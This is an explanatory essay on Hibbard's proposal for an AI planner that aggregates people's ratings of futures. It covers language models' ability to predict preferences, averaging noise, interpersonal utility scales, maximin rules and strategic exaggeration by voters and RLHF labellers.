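| | People | GPT-5.4, answering at once | GPT-5.4, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a randomly chosen person | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Same choice when asked again | 74% | 92% | 94% |
| Value of a longer life, relative to income | 1 | 1.44 | 2.26 |
| Weight of hardship at work, relative to income | 1 | 0.68 | 1.75 |

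The top row looks startling, because the model predicted a stranger's choice better than another person's choice did. Abdel Haq and colleagues explain much of this by noise. They assume that a person answers at random with probability ν and otherwise states a fixed preference, in which case the same person's two answers have a correlation of (1 − ν)². The correlation was 0.49 for people who saw the same pair again four weeks later, so:

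ν = 1 − √0.49 = 0.30

People behaved as if they were answering at random three times in ten. For the model, the figure was below one in ten.

The rest of the disagreement between people reflects real differences in what they want. After removing the noise, the researchers estimate that on average 80 per cent of people prefer one life in a pair and 20 per cent prefer the other. A model that always picked the majority's favourite would have a correlation of 0.38 or 0.39 with people's answers. GPT-5.4 reached 0.33 when it answered at once and 0.36 when it reasoned. The researchers calculate from this that it picked the majority's favourite in 86 per cent of pairs without reasoning and 92 per cent with it. These estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the true figures could be much lower or as high as 100 per cent.

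The model also did well at predicting how people valued the stories as wholes. With income, lifespan and the other varied details held constant, it ranked the stories largely as people did, and the differences in value were similar in size. It did worse on specific trade-offs. When it reasoned before answering, it gave a longer life more than twice as much weight against income as people did, even though reasoning made it better at predicting their choices. A planner that relied on that version would spend too much on longevity by the public's standards, and testing how well the model predicted choices would not reveal the problem.

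### Predicting Ann in particular

A model that can predict what most people prefer may not be able to predict what a particular person prefers. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't establish whether a model can reveal the preferences of specific individuals. They told GPT-5.4 each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children, and then also the person's answers to eight questions about matters such as risk, money and long life. The model changed many of its choices, but they agreed with the person's choices about as well as before. With all the information, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered at once and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned.

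In the survey of 126 aspects, Benjamin and colleagues found that people's values differ far more within demographic groups than between them. Two married 40-year-old mothers, for example, may want quite different things. This may explain why demographic facts helped so little.

Language models seem to predict people's answers better when given richer information about them. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered a long social survey in each person's place. It matched about 69 per cent of their answers. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81 per cent of their own earlier answers, so the model did 85 per cent as well as they did. A model given only demographic facts scored 71 per cent on the same measure.

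Accuracy figures can overstate how well a model distinguishes between people. If nearly everyone answers 4 on a five-point scale, a model that always predicts 4 will be close to nearly every answer but unable to tell people apart. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025) found this problem when it compared people with simulated versions of themselves across 19 studies. The simulations were 75 per cent accurate, but so were generic characters built from demographics alone, and the correlation between people's answers and those of their own simulations was only about 0.2. Detailed personal information did raise the correlation. The simulations were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so an AI that relied on such predictions would serve those people best.

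These experiments show that predicting averages well is weak evidence that a model can predict individuals well. They didn't test how a particular person would rate their own possible futures. They also don't limit how accurate Hibbard's AI could be, since it would have years of observation and a much stronger model.

Even an AI that uses only the average has to predict how strongly a minority feels, because that affects the average. Suppose 80 residents of a village prefer plan A by 0.05 each, and the other 20, whose fields it would flood, prefer plan B by 0.40 each. B is ahead on average by (20 × 0.40 − 80 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.04. If the AI's models of all 100 residents give the typical resident's answer, A is ahead by 0.05, and the AI chooses the plan that floods the fields. This is a realistic danger, because all six models in Powdthavee's study understated how much satisfaction varies among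 people with similar incomes.

### What averaging removes

Hibbard compares averaging to a low-pass filter, a device that lets slow signals through and blocks rapid fluctuations. How well it works depends on whether people's errors are independent. If each rating has a typical error of σ, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of an average over n people is:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

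If each person's rating has a typical error of σ = 0.2 and the errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average over a million people has a typical error of 0.0002, and Hibbard is right that the inconsistencies vanish. But if the errors have a correlation of just 0.05, averaging over a million people instead of a hundred only reduces the typical error from 0.049 to 0.045.

Averaging many people's ratings cancels out most private moods and the random error that makes people contradict themselves within the hour, because these are nearly independent from person to person. It doesn't remove errors that shift many people's ratings in the same direction, such as those caused by a misleading question, a frightening week in the news, or a common failure to foresee adaptation. But a shared error changes the decision between two plans only if it affects one more than the other. Gloomy weather may lower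 everyone's ratings of both plans equally, while if everyone overestimates the lasting pleasure of a new stadium, the stadium gains an advantage that adding more raters won't remove.

Errors are less independent when models replace people. If the same system produces every resident's model, its mistakes recur in all of them, and a million simulated answers may be little more informative than a few. For example, when GPT-5.4 answered immediately, the order of the two stories affected its choice about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Shuffling the order cancels this bias, but repeating the question in the same order would never have revealed it.

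Designers won't think of every such habit in advance, but they can detect biased models using the same random sample of real people that can expose a dishonest operator. If ratings vary from person to person by about 0.2, the average of 1,000 real answers has a typical error of 0.006, small enough to reveal a bias of 0.02 in the models. The sample can't reveal a mistake that the 1,000 people share with everyone else. To find that, someone would have to ask people again after the stadium had been open for a few years.

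## Can ratings from different people be added together?

An AI that had an accurate rating of every plan from every resident would still have to combine those ratings. Hibbard's design adds them up, but it isn't obvious that numbers from different people can be added. Even Bentham, who wanted to maximise total happiness, had doubts, remarking that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears" (quoted in Binmore, 2009, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*).

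### No fixed zero or unit

A person's preferences among gambles determine their utilities except for the zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, just as the same temperature can be 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit. If utilities of 0.3 and 0.6 describe Ben's preferences between two options, so do 0.6 and 1.2. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, points out that utilities alone therefore give no meaning to the claim that one person's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as another's for beer over vodka.

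The choice of unit can change what the AI does. In the earlier example, Ann rated option A 0.5 above option B, Ben rated B 0.3 above A, and Cal rated them equally. If we multiply Ben's numbers by k, A's lead over B becomes:

0.5 − 0.3k + 0

This is negative whenever k is greater than 5/3. Doubling Ben's numbers would therefore switch the AI's choice to B, even though nobody's preferences had changed. Adding a constant to Ben's numbers would still not affect the choice.

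Economists have long doubted that evidence could settle the right value of k. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes William Stanley Jevons, who thought that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another. If it were more sensitive in every respect, nobody could find out. List compares the problem to translation, using the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of a speaker of an unknown language who says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine argued that no observation could decide between such translations. People still translate successfully because they rely on shared conventions. List concludes that utilities can be compared in a similar way if people add an agreed assumption to the evidence, such as that certain states have the same value for everyone, or that some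 observable sign always goes with the same amount of utility.

An AI can't easily avoid such assumptions by using only people's rankings. Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets four modest conditions. The rule must work for any set of preferences and rank one option above another if everybody does. Its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person may always get their way. List notes that the result still holds if the rule also uses the strength of each person's preferences, measured on that person's own scale. It no longer holds if the rule uses comparisons of utility between people.

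Hibbard accepts that there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's values. But he argues that an AI unable to combine them could serve only one person, who would become a dictator if the AI were powerful. This is a good reason to adopt some common scale, though it doesn't show which one.

### Capped and stretched scales

Hibbard limits every rating to a scale from 0 to 1. He likens this limit to "one person, one vote" and considers it a fair way to settle disagreements.

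Even with the cap, some people have more influence than others. Ann affects the choice more than Ben because her ratings are further apart, so the scheme resembles an election where voters can give each candidate any score up to 1.

A stretched scale makes everyone use the whole range. It sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and their best to 1, and moves the others in proportion:

stretched rating = (rating − lowest rating) / (highest rating − lowest rating)

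Ann's ratings of A and B become 1 and 0, and Ben's become 0 and 1. Cal's ratings can't be stretched because his highest and lowest are the same, so the formula would divide by zero. The AI chose A on the capped scale, but now the options tie.

With only two options, stretching turns every preference, however weak, into a full vote. If Cal came to prefer B by 0.001, B would win by two votes to one. Stretching discards what Ann and Ben reported about the strength of their preferences. The AI should take account of the difference between their ratings if Ann has more at stake, but not if she merely spreads her answers more widely.

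Stretching can help people who have learned to expect little, such as Devi, who has never had clean water. On the capped scale, the AI built Edward's golf course instead of a pump for her village. On a stretched scale the two projects tie, which is better for Devi but still a poor result. But stretching would also give a man who slightly prefers green paint on the village hall as much say as a woman who would lose her home.

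The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose planners add option C, Cal rates all three options equally, and Ann and Ben keep their ratings of A and B the same.

| Ratings of C | Stretched total for A | Stretched total for B | Stretched total for C | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann 0.4, Ben 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Ann 0, Ben 0.3 | 1 | 1.44 | 0 | B |

C comes last in both cases, but it determines whether A or B wins. In the first row, it lengthens Ben's scale, so his preference for B counts for less. In the second, it does the same to Ann's preference for A. Someone who controlled the list of options could therefore control the outcome. On a capped scale, adding C wouldn't affect the choice between A and B, provided people rated each option separately.

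Stretching the scales separately for each decision can lead an AI to make circular choices. Suppose three people rank three plans in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. An AI that compared the plans in pairs would replace B with A, A with C, and then C with B. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that other ways of rescaling each decision separately, using statistics such as the average or the spread, can also produce circular choices.

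They prefer to set each person's scale once, using all the decisions that might arise. This also allows one decision to matter more to Ann and another more to Ben. It is hard in practice because somebody has to know how today's options compare with everything else a person might ever face. Hibbard's AI could at least query its models of people for those comparisons.

### Arguments for the stretched sum

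Several economists have tried to derive the stretched scale from general principles, starting from a theorem Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose individuals and a planner all have consistent preferences among gambles, and the planner agrees whenever everyone prefers one gamble to another. Harsanyi showed that the planner must then maximise a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. But the theorem does not determine the weights, as *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) explains, so a planner could count Ann's utilities ten times as heavily as Ben's.

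Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived how to weight each person's utilities by relaxing Arrow's conditions. They proved that only relative utilitarianism, which rescales everyone's utilities to the same range and adds them up, meets the relaxed conditions.

Dhillon and Mertens mainly change Arrow's requirement that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how each person orders those two. An example adapted from Brandl shows why someone might drop this requirement. Ann and Ben are choosing a holiday. Ann gives the coast 1 and the mountains 0, and Ben does the opposite. A lake looks like an excellent compromise if both give it 0.9 and a bad one if both give it 0.1. Under Arrow's condition, the group ranking must be the same in both cases, because neither person's order of preference has changed. Dhillon and Mertens allow the ranking to reflect how strong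 the preferences are.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler proof with three main conditions:

1. The rate at which the planner trades Ann's interests against Ben's depends only on Ann's and Ben's own preferences.
2. That rate doesn't depend on redundant options, which everybody considers equivalent to some gamble among the other options.
3. The planner treats everyone alike.

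The first condition prevents a planner from giving people extra weight because their wishes differ sharply from everyone else's. The second prevents it from giving people less weight because it disapproves of their tastes. Someone who wants an AI to protect minorities may therefore accept the second and reject the first. Börgers and Choo present the conditions as a description of how a planner might choose, and take no position on how it should choose.

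Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, argue on ethical grounds that a planner should be indifferent when two people have conflicting preferences of equal strength and nobody else cares. Their way of measuring strength is more open to objection than the principle itself. For each option, they find the gamble between a person's best and worst outcomes that the person considers equally good, then compare the chances of the best outcome. Getting one's best outcome instead of one's worst therefore counts equally for everyone. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this treats people as having equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not". They defend it as an ethical principle, following the economist Lionel Robbins, but their proof can't establish that people's capacities are equal.

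### Hausman's objection

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995), Hausman argues that some theories of well-being require the zero-one rule, which stretches everyone's scale to run from zero to one, and that this counts against those theories. He takes literally the view that well-being is the satisfaction of preferences. On that view, a person at the very bottom of their own ranking has no satisfaction at all, so two people at the bottom must be equally badly off. Likewise, two people at the top must be equally well off. If everyone's scale has a top and a bottom, the zero-one rule is then the only correct way to compare them. This argument doesn't appeal to fairness. It applies to rankings of everything a person has ever conceived of, so it doesn't support stretching the scale to fit the few options in a single decision.

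Suppose Ines and Max have the same health, home and income, and the same worst fears. Ines can imagine nothing better than a slightly larger flat, while Max dreams of palaces. Ines is near the top of her scale and Max is near the middle of his, so the rule implies, oddly, that she is much better off. Hausman agrees that the preference theory implies this, and he counts it against the theory. He concludes that well-being can't be the satisfaction of preferences, because a theory of well-being has to support ethically acceptable comparisons.

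In a critical note with the same title, Weintraub (1996) replies that Hausman has not shown that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences. Weintraub adds that if every theory of well-being had to support ethically acceptable comparisons, other plausible theories would fail too. Hedonism might be one of them, since pleasures are also hard to compare between people.

Hausman's conclusion is a weaker objection to a voting rule than to a theory of well-being. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three reasons for putting people's utilities on a common scale: believing that the utilities really do compare that way, thinking the scale is fair even if they don't, or needing a scale to reach an agreement because there is no fact of the matter. A designer with either of the last two reasons can stretch Ines's and Max's scales without believing that Ines is better off. Hibbard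 also defends his cap on grounds of fairness, so Hausman's argument doesn't undermine that defence, but the average rating then isn't necessarily the average level of well-being.

### Equal influence through equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues agree that a common scale should give everyone equal say, but deny that stretching scales to the same length achieves this. Their paper is mainly about people who are unsure which moral theory is right, but the mathematics is the same. In their example, Sophie could save her family from a murderer by lying. She is 99 per cent confident in a theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and gives 1 per cent to a theory that forbids all lying. If both scales have the same length, the lie is as bad on the second as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so her 1 per cent confidence is enough to forbid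 it.

Something similar can happen with people. Suppose one resident, sincerely or to gain influence, rates every future with a phone mast at 0 and every future without one at 1. Twenty neighbours reserve 0 for disasters and 1 for triumphs, and each rates the future with the mast 0.04 higher than the one without it. Their preferences add up to 0.8 in favour of the mast, which is less than the one resident's 1 against it, so the total favours the future without the mast. Capping everyone's scale or stretching it to a common range would not prevent this, because all the residents already use the full range from 0 to 1.

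Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose equalising the variance of people's ratings, which measures how far they typically lie from their average. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so dividing each person's ratings by their standard deviation has the desired effect. Suppose Fay likes one of four plans and Gus likes two others:

| Plan | Fay | Gus | Stretched total | Total with equal variance |
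|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both people's ratings range from 0 to 1, so stretching leaves them unchanged and three plans tie. But the standard deviations differ:

- Fay's average is 0.25 and her standard deviation is √[(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4] = 0.43.
- Gus's average is 0.5 and his standard deviation is √[(4 × 0.5²) / 4] = 0.50.

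Dividing by these numbers gives Fay's favourite 2.31 points and each of Gus's favourites 2, so plan 1 wins.

There are two arguments for this rule. In the first, a person's ratings are a point in space, with one coordinate for each plan. Someone who rates every plan the same has no influence on the choice, so the distance from a person's ratings to the nearest uniform set measures their influence. Fay's ratings are 0.87 away and Gus's are 1.0 away. These distances are proportional to the standard deviations, so equalising the variance gives everyone the same distance.

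The second argument adapts the idea of voting power, the chance that someone's vote decides an election. A decisive vote matters more when the voter cares more about the result, so the argument multiplies the chance of changing the outcome by how much better the new outcome is on that person's scale. A proof shows that only equal variance makes this product the same for everyone, if the AI uses the same scale to choose plans and to measure what people gain.

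Both arguments depend on choices that someone could reasonably make differently. If distance means only the largest single difference, the first argument supports stretching instead. If it means the sum of the differences, it supports equalising people's average distance from their median rating. The second argument, without the allowance for how much people care, supports equalising the average gap between pairs of ratings. Relative to Gus, these rules would give Fay the following weights:

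| What the rule equalises | Fay's weight relative to Gus |
|---|---|
| Range (stretched scale) | 1.00 |
| Variance | 1.15 |
| Average gap between pairs | 1.33 |
| Average distance from the median | 2.00 |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance because it is the only rule that both arguments support, and they describe their conclusion as tentative.

Another weakness of equal variance is that it depends on how planners count the options. Suppose they list plan 1 twice, once with a blue door and once with a red one. Fay and Gus now each like two plans out of five, so their standard deviations are equal and Fay's advantage disappears. The stretched scale doesn't change, because an extra copy of a plan can't alter anyone's best or worst outcome. This is why Börgers and Choo's condition on redundant options favours the stretched scale. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would weight each option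 by the probability, before any evidence, of having to consider it. The designers of an AI that plans for a society would have to supply those probabilities.

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) helps explain why the dispute is so hard to settle. It shows that the most widely studied ways of combining people's preferences among gambles all amount to adding utilities in a common unit and differ only in the unit, so a designer has to choose a unit. On the stretched scale, for instance, the unit is in effect the step from a person's worst outcome to their best.

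### Giving more weight to the worst off

Hibbard also considers whether an AI should add up ratings at all. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), rejected the idea of judging a society by its average utility. He argued that people who didn't know their own place in society would accept economic inequality only if it benefited the worst off as much as possible. Equation 7.14 of Hibbard's book turns this into a rule for ratings, in which only the lowest one counts:

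u(z′) = min u_d(z′), over all people d

Equation 7.15 is a compromise between this rule and the plain average:

u(z′) = Σ f(u_d(z′)) / |D|

Here f is the same function as before, rising more steeply at the bottom of the scale than at the top. Hibbard compares it to progressive taxation and means-tested benefits. The table applies the rules to Ann, Ben and Cal. The gentle curve is the earlier example, f(u) = (3u − u²)/2, and the steep curve is f(u) = (1 − e^(−5u)) / (1 − e^(−5)).

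| Rule | Option A | Option B | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of capped ratings | 0.43 | 0.37 | A |
| Sum of stretched ratings | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Lowest rating only | 0.1 | 0.1 | Tie |
| Average with the gentle curve | 0.50 | 0.46 | A |
| Average with the steep curve | 0.72 | 0.74 | B |

The lowest-rating rule protects whoever is at the bottom, because no gain to anyone else can make up for a loss to that person. Here Cal gives both options the lowest rating, 0.1, so they tie and Ann's and Ben's ratings don't matter. A single person whom nothing could satisfy would make the AI indifferent between most plans. Hibbard also thinks the rule is politically unrealistic, since even the most progressive societies don't help only their least contented members.

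Deaths are another problem for Hibbard. If the AI scores dead people as 0, the lowest rating stays at 0 after anyone dies. If it leaves them out, it can gain from the death of the least contented person. Without Cal, the lowest ratings would rise to 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B. Hibbard prefers equation 7.15 for these reasons.

The curve protects people at the bottom without ignoring everyone else, but the amount of protection depends on its shape. A still ranks higher under the gentle curve, even though it leaves Ben at 0.3, while B ranks higher under the steep curve. Hibbard doesn't specify a curve, so the designers would have to choose one.

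These rules also require more from the ratings than the plain average does. List distinguishes comparing gains from comparing levels. To add up ratings, the AI only has to know that a rise of 0.1 means as much for Ann as for Ben. To find the lowest rating, it has to know that Cal at 0.1 is worse off than Ben at 0.3. The curve requires both kinds of comparison. If Cal gives low numbers to everything, the average isn't affected, but the curve gives extra weight to any gain of his. Aziz (2019) notes in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* that adding utilities favours people who report large numbers, while looking only at the lowest favours people who report small ones.

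The person with the lowest rating may not be the person in greatest need. Without either project, Devi rated her life at 0.6 and Edward, who has every comfort, rated his at 0.5. The lowest rating is Edward's 0.5 if the AI builds the pump and Devi's 0.6 if it builds the golf course. An AI following the rule meant to help the worst off would therefore build the golf course. Rawls avoided this problem by comparing people's shares of goods such as income and liberties, which are objective measures.

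### Do objective measures compare people better?

Defenders of objective measures can say that such measures never face this problem. A year of life lasts as long for Devi as for Edward, and a dollar is the same amount of money for both. Neither can gain influence by using a scale differently, and an outsider can check the figures.

List agrees that comparing incomes is straightforward but doubts that income is always what matters morally. In some contexts, access to health care or education may be more relevant. The same resources can also benefit some people much more than others. Someone who spends a third of their income on a wheelchair and taxis is worse off than a neighbour with the same income and no such costs. Sen made this objection to measuring people's resources, and proposed comparing what they are able to do and be.

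Money is an especially poor guide when it measures what people would pay. If Edward would pay $5,000 for the golf course and Devi could pay only $50 for the pump, a planner that adds up dollars will build the golf course. Economists sometimes use a more refined measure, which is how much money each person would need, at the same fixed prices, to be as well off as they are now. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* shows that even these amounts may not be comparable between people, and that using them can reverse the ranking that comparable utilities would give.

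Other objective measures assume an answer to the same question. Quality-adjusted life years count a year of full health as 1 for everybody, whether or not everybody gets the same benefit from it. The HDI's formula treats a doubling of average income as equally valuable in any country below the formula's upper limit on income. These assumptions resemble Karni and Weymark's decision to treat people as having equal capacities for well-being. The assumptions may be fair, but using a common unit doesn't show that they are true.

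Such assumptions are much safer for some goods than for others. Dirty water makes almost anyone ill, so counting days of illness is a reasonable way to compare Devi's need with Edward's. That comparison would lead the AI to build the pump. An hour of choir practice might be the best part of one person's week and a chore for another, so a planner that counted those hours would learn little about either person's well-being.

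Designers could also use objective descriptions to set the scale for people's own ratings. They might describe the same two futures to everyone, such as a life of constant severe pain and a life of good health and secure income, and rescale each person's ratings so that the first scores 0 and the second scores 1. This would follow List's suggestion of giving certain states the same value for everyone. Hibbard fixes one such value by scoring every dead person at 0.

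The method works only if the difference between the two futures matters greatly to everyone. Suppose the first future were a life of modest comfort and the second a life of luxury, and a monk rated them at 0.45 and 0.55. Because he cares so little about luxury, rescaling would multiply all the differences between his ratings by ten and give him far more influence than his neighbours.

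## Why do ratings that never vary have no influence?

Cal rates options A and B both at 0.1, which adds the same amount to each total, so the AI chooses as if he weren't there. Hibbard mentions this as a reason to trust self-assessed utilities, because a person who condemns or praises every possible future can't influence the AI's choice.

The result follows from simple algebra. Suppose one person gives every outcome the same number, c, and the other people's ratings of A and B add up to S(A) and S(B). With n people in all, the gap between the two averages is:

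(S(A) + c)/n − (S(B) + c)/n = (S(A) − S(B))/n

The person's constant rating, c, cancels, so it doesn't matter whether it is 0.1 or 0.9. Leaving the person out would reduce n by one, which would widen the gap but couldn't reverse it.

Ratings that never vary have no influence even when a plan's results are uncertain. The probabilities of a plan's possible results add up to 1, so someone who rates every result at c adds c to every plan's expected score. Hibbard's AI also adds up ratings over successive moments, multiplying by a discount γ for each step into the future, so this person adds c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ), to every plan. If the AI passes ratings through the curve f, which gives more weight to low ratings, the person adds f(c) to every total.

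The table compares the results with and without Cal. In the second row, A has a 30 per cent chance of failing and leaving everyone at 0.1.

| Rule | With Cal | Without Cal |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | A 0.43, B 0.37: A wins | A 0.60, B 0.50: A wins |
| Average rating when A may fail | A 0.33, B 0.37: B wins | A 0.45, B 0.50: B wins |
| Average with the gentle curve | A 0.50, B 0.46: A wins | A 0.68, B 0.62: A wins |
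| Average with the steep curve | A 0.72, B 0.74: B wins | A 0.89, B 0.91: B wins |
| Lowest rating only | A 0.1, B 0.1: tie | A 0.3, B 0.4: B wins |

The lowest-rating rule is the exception because it doesn't add ratings up. Cal's rating is the lowest whichever option the AI picks, so the AI no longer has a reason to prefer B. If he had rated both options at 0.9, B would have won. Under this rule, someone who rates every option the same can block a choice only if that rating is low.

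Ratings like Cal's can't be stretched, so Brandl gives a completely indifferent person a utility of 0 for everything, which has the same effect as leaving them out. Brandl's rule also averages people's beliefs about what will happen, again leaving out anyone who is completely indifferent. A weather forecaster who didn't care when the town held its fair would have no influence on the estimated chance of rain.

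### Nearly equal ratings

Suppose Cal rates A at 0.50 and B at 0.52. On a capped scale, his ratings cut A's total lead from 0.20 to 0.18, and A still wins. On a stretched scale, even this weak preference counts as a full vote, and B wins.

Under the stretched scale, Cal therefore goes from having no vote to having a full one. A gap of 0.02 could easily be noise, since single survey answers have a typical error of about 0.11. Equalising the variance of people's ratings has the same fault, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies tiny differences.

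The capped scale avoids the jump but, as with the phone mast, lets one person outweigh many others. In an example from *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018), 98 voters rate candidate A one point above B on a scale from 0 to 100, but B wins because a 99th voter gives A 0 and B 100. If everyone is honest, that may be the right result, since the 98 barely care who wins and the other voter cares enormously. But someone who only slightly preferred B could cast the same ballot.

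### Why Hibbard counts this as a safeguard

Any amount that a person adds to all their ratings cancels, just as c does. A resident who hates the government and marks every future down by 0.3 in protest gains nothing. This is an advantage over schemes that help whoever reports the greatest hardship, which reward complaining.

The curve partly removes this advantage. Suppose Ben lowers both his ratings by 0.3, so that A gets 0 and B gets 0.3. The gap is still 0.3, but it now falls on a steeper part of the gentle curve, where it counts for 0.405 instead of 0.315. A's lead in the totals falls from 0.11 to 0.02. So an AI that gives extra help to unhappy people gives everyone a reason to understate their happiness.

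The safeguard also applies beyond subjective measures. A corrupt official who gave every future the same score would be just as harmless, and a person whose health, schooling and income were the same under every plan would drop out of a comparison based on an index. That person would drop out because the recorded facts don't differ between plans, whereas with self-assessed utilities, people drop out because they don't report a difference.

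And the safeguard applies only to people whose ratings don't vary. Anyone trying to manipulate the AI would make sure that theirs did.

### Exaggeration pays

If Ben honestly rates A at 0.3 and B at 0.6, A wins by 1.3 to 1.1. If he reports 0 and 1 instead, B wins by 1.5 to 1.0. The cap limits how much he can exaggerate, but he can still get the option he prefers by lying.

Ann can respond by reporting 1 for A and 0 for B, which makes the totals equal at 1.1, the same tie as on a stretched scale. Once both have exaggerated, their reports no longer show that Ann cares more about the choice than Ben does. Capturing that difference was the main reason for using a capped scale.

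*Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (2017) points out that with only two options, this tactic can never backfire, and nobody has to guess how others will vote. In one of its examples, six strategic voters out of 99 overturn a landslide. Exaggeration is riskier with three or more options. If Ben gives a compromise a 1 to keep A out, he may help the compromise beat B, his favourite.

Even so, Nuñez and Laslier (2010), in *Overstating*, find that strategic voters in large elections with many candidates will exaggerate their ratings. A finely graded scale then has the same possible results as a cruder one, because voters use only its ends. Voters in small electorates may have no need to exaggerate, but an AI planning for a whole society would have a very large electorate.

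Real voters may be more honest than the theory predicts. During the French presidential election of 2012, 2,340 people at five polling stations tried other voting methods in an experiment. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) reports that voters in Saint-Étienne said which candidates they approved of and also marked each one 0, 1 or 2. On about 53 per cent of the ballots analysed, at least one approved candidate got only a 1. Someone exaggerating as much as possible would have given every approved candidate a 2. But these votes didn't count, so voters had nothing to gain by exaggerating. People might exaggerate more if an AI were using their ratings to decide where to build a motorway.

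Strategic voting can sometimes be informative. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (2022) describes simulations by Lehtinen in which voters with strong preferences were more likely to vote strategically than voters with weak ones, so the results reflected how much people cared. This helps voting methods that collect only rankings. Ratings already record how much people care, so strategic voting can do more harm to methods that use them.

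### Can training make honesty pay?

People who compare answers for AI developers have a similar opportunity. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats them as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their judgements.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a single labeller, who disagrees with all the others, overstates a preference about a feature of the answers that nobody really cares about. In the worst case, the resulting model is almost as bad for the group as it could be.

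A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total for k labellers, or a tenth for ten labellers. Their proof uses a classic theorem about voting. In the worst case, a strategyproof method must either always follow the same labeller or always choose between the same two options.

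Their partial remedy estimates how much weight each labeller gives to each feature of an answer, then takes the median weight for each feature. If Ben's weight is above the median, raising it does not change the median. The method also allows for error by assuming the least favourable weights that fit the data. Labellers gain little by lying, and the method approaches the best result as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow, provided that the AI can adjust each feature independently.

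Medians give influence to people who don't care which plan is chosen. If the AI chose the plan with the highest median rating, Cal's rating of 0.1 for both plans would make the medians 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so B would win. If he rated both at 0.95, the medians would be 0.9 and 0.6, and A would win. Cal's general mood would decide the result even though he is indifferent between the plans. Designers who switch from averages to medians to discourage exaggeration therefore lose Hibbard's safeguard.

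Another approach ignores how strong preferences are. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that a method is strategyproof if it counts only which answer each person prefers on each question. They also show that ordinary preference-based training comes close to this when labellers answer consistently and the training questions resemble those the model is later asked. It then has the same effect as picking a random labeller for each question and following their choice. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues criticise estimate each labeller's preferences separately, including their strength, which gives labellers a reason to exaggerate.

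Ignoring the strength of preferences can badly hurt a minority. In the village where 80 people prefer plan A by 0.05 and 20 people would lose their fields to flooding under it, plan A wins by 80 votes to 20. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in such cases the result can be worse than the best plan by any amount. But they found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI models' answers. They estimate strength from how consistently people choose, so someone who answers carelessly appears to have weak preferences.

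Another approach, proposed in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), is meant to give workers more influence or pay in the long run if they report truthfully. That could work where a platform can tell whose answers were accurate. It would be much harder with well-being, because nobody can independently check whether a future is worth 0.6 or 0.9 to Ann.

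### Would modelled people exaggerate?

Hibbard's AI would query a model of Ben. The model has nothing to gain from the AI's choice, but it should give Ben's answer, so an accurate model would exaggerate if Ben would. Hibbard also wants developers to be open about how the system works, so Ben would know that extreme ratings carry more weight.

Ben has little reason to exaggerate if his rating is one of billions, though he also loses nothing by doing so. Misleading the system about his real preferences would be harder, because the system has data on what he does as well as what he says. If he claims that he couldn't bear to live near a road but happily rents a flat beside one, a good model should reproduce both the claim and the behaviour. But the AI uses only the number he would give. Designers could have it discount ratings that don't fit a person's behaviour, but the AI would then be judging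 how much people really care.

*Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) analyses a related game in which people decide how much to reveal to the AI that represents them. They reveal more when their preferences conflict. Some members can gain by being strategic, but the group never does better than it would by deciding without AI.

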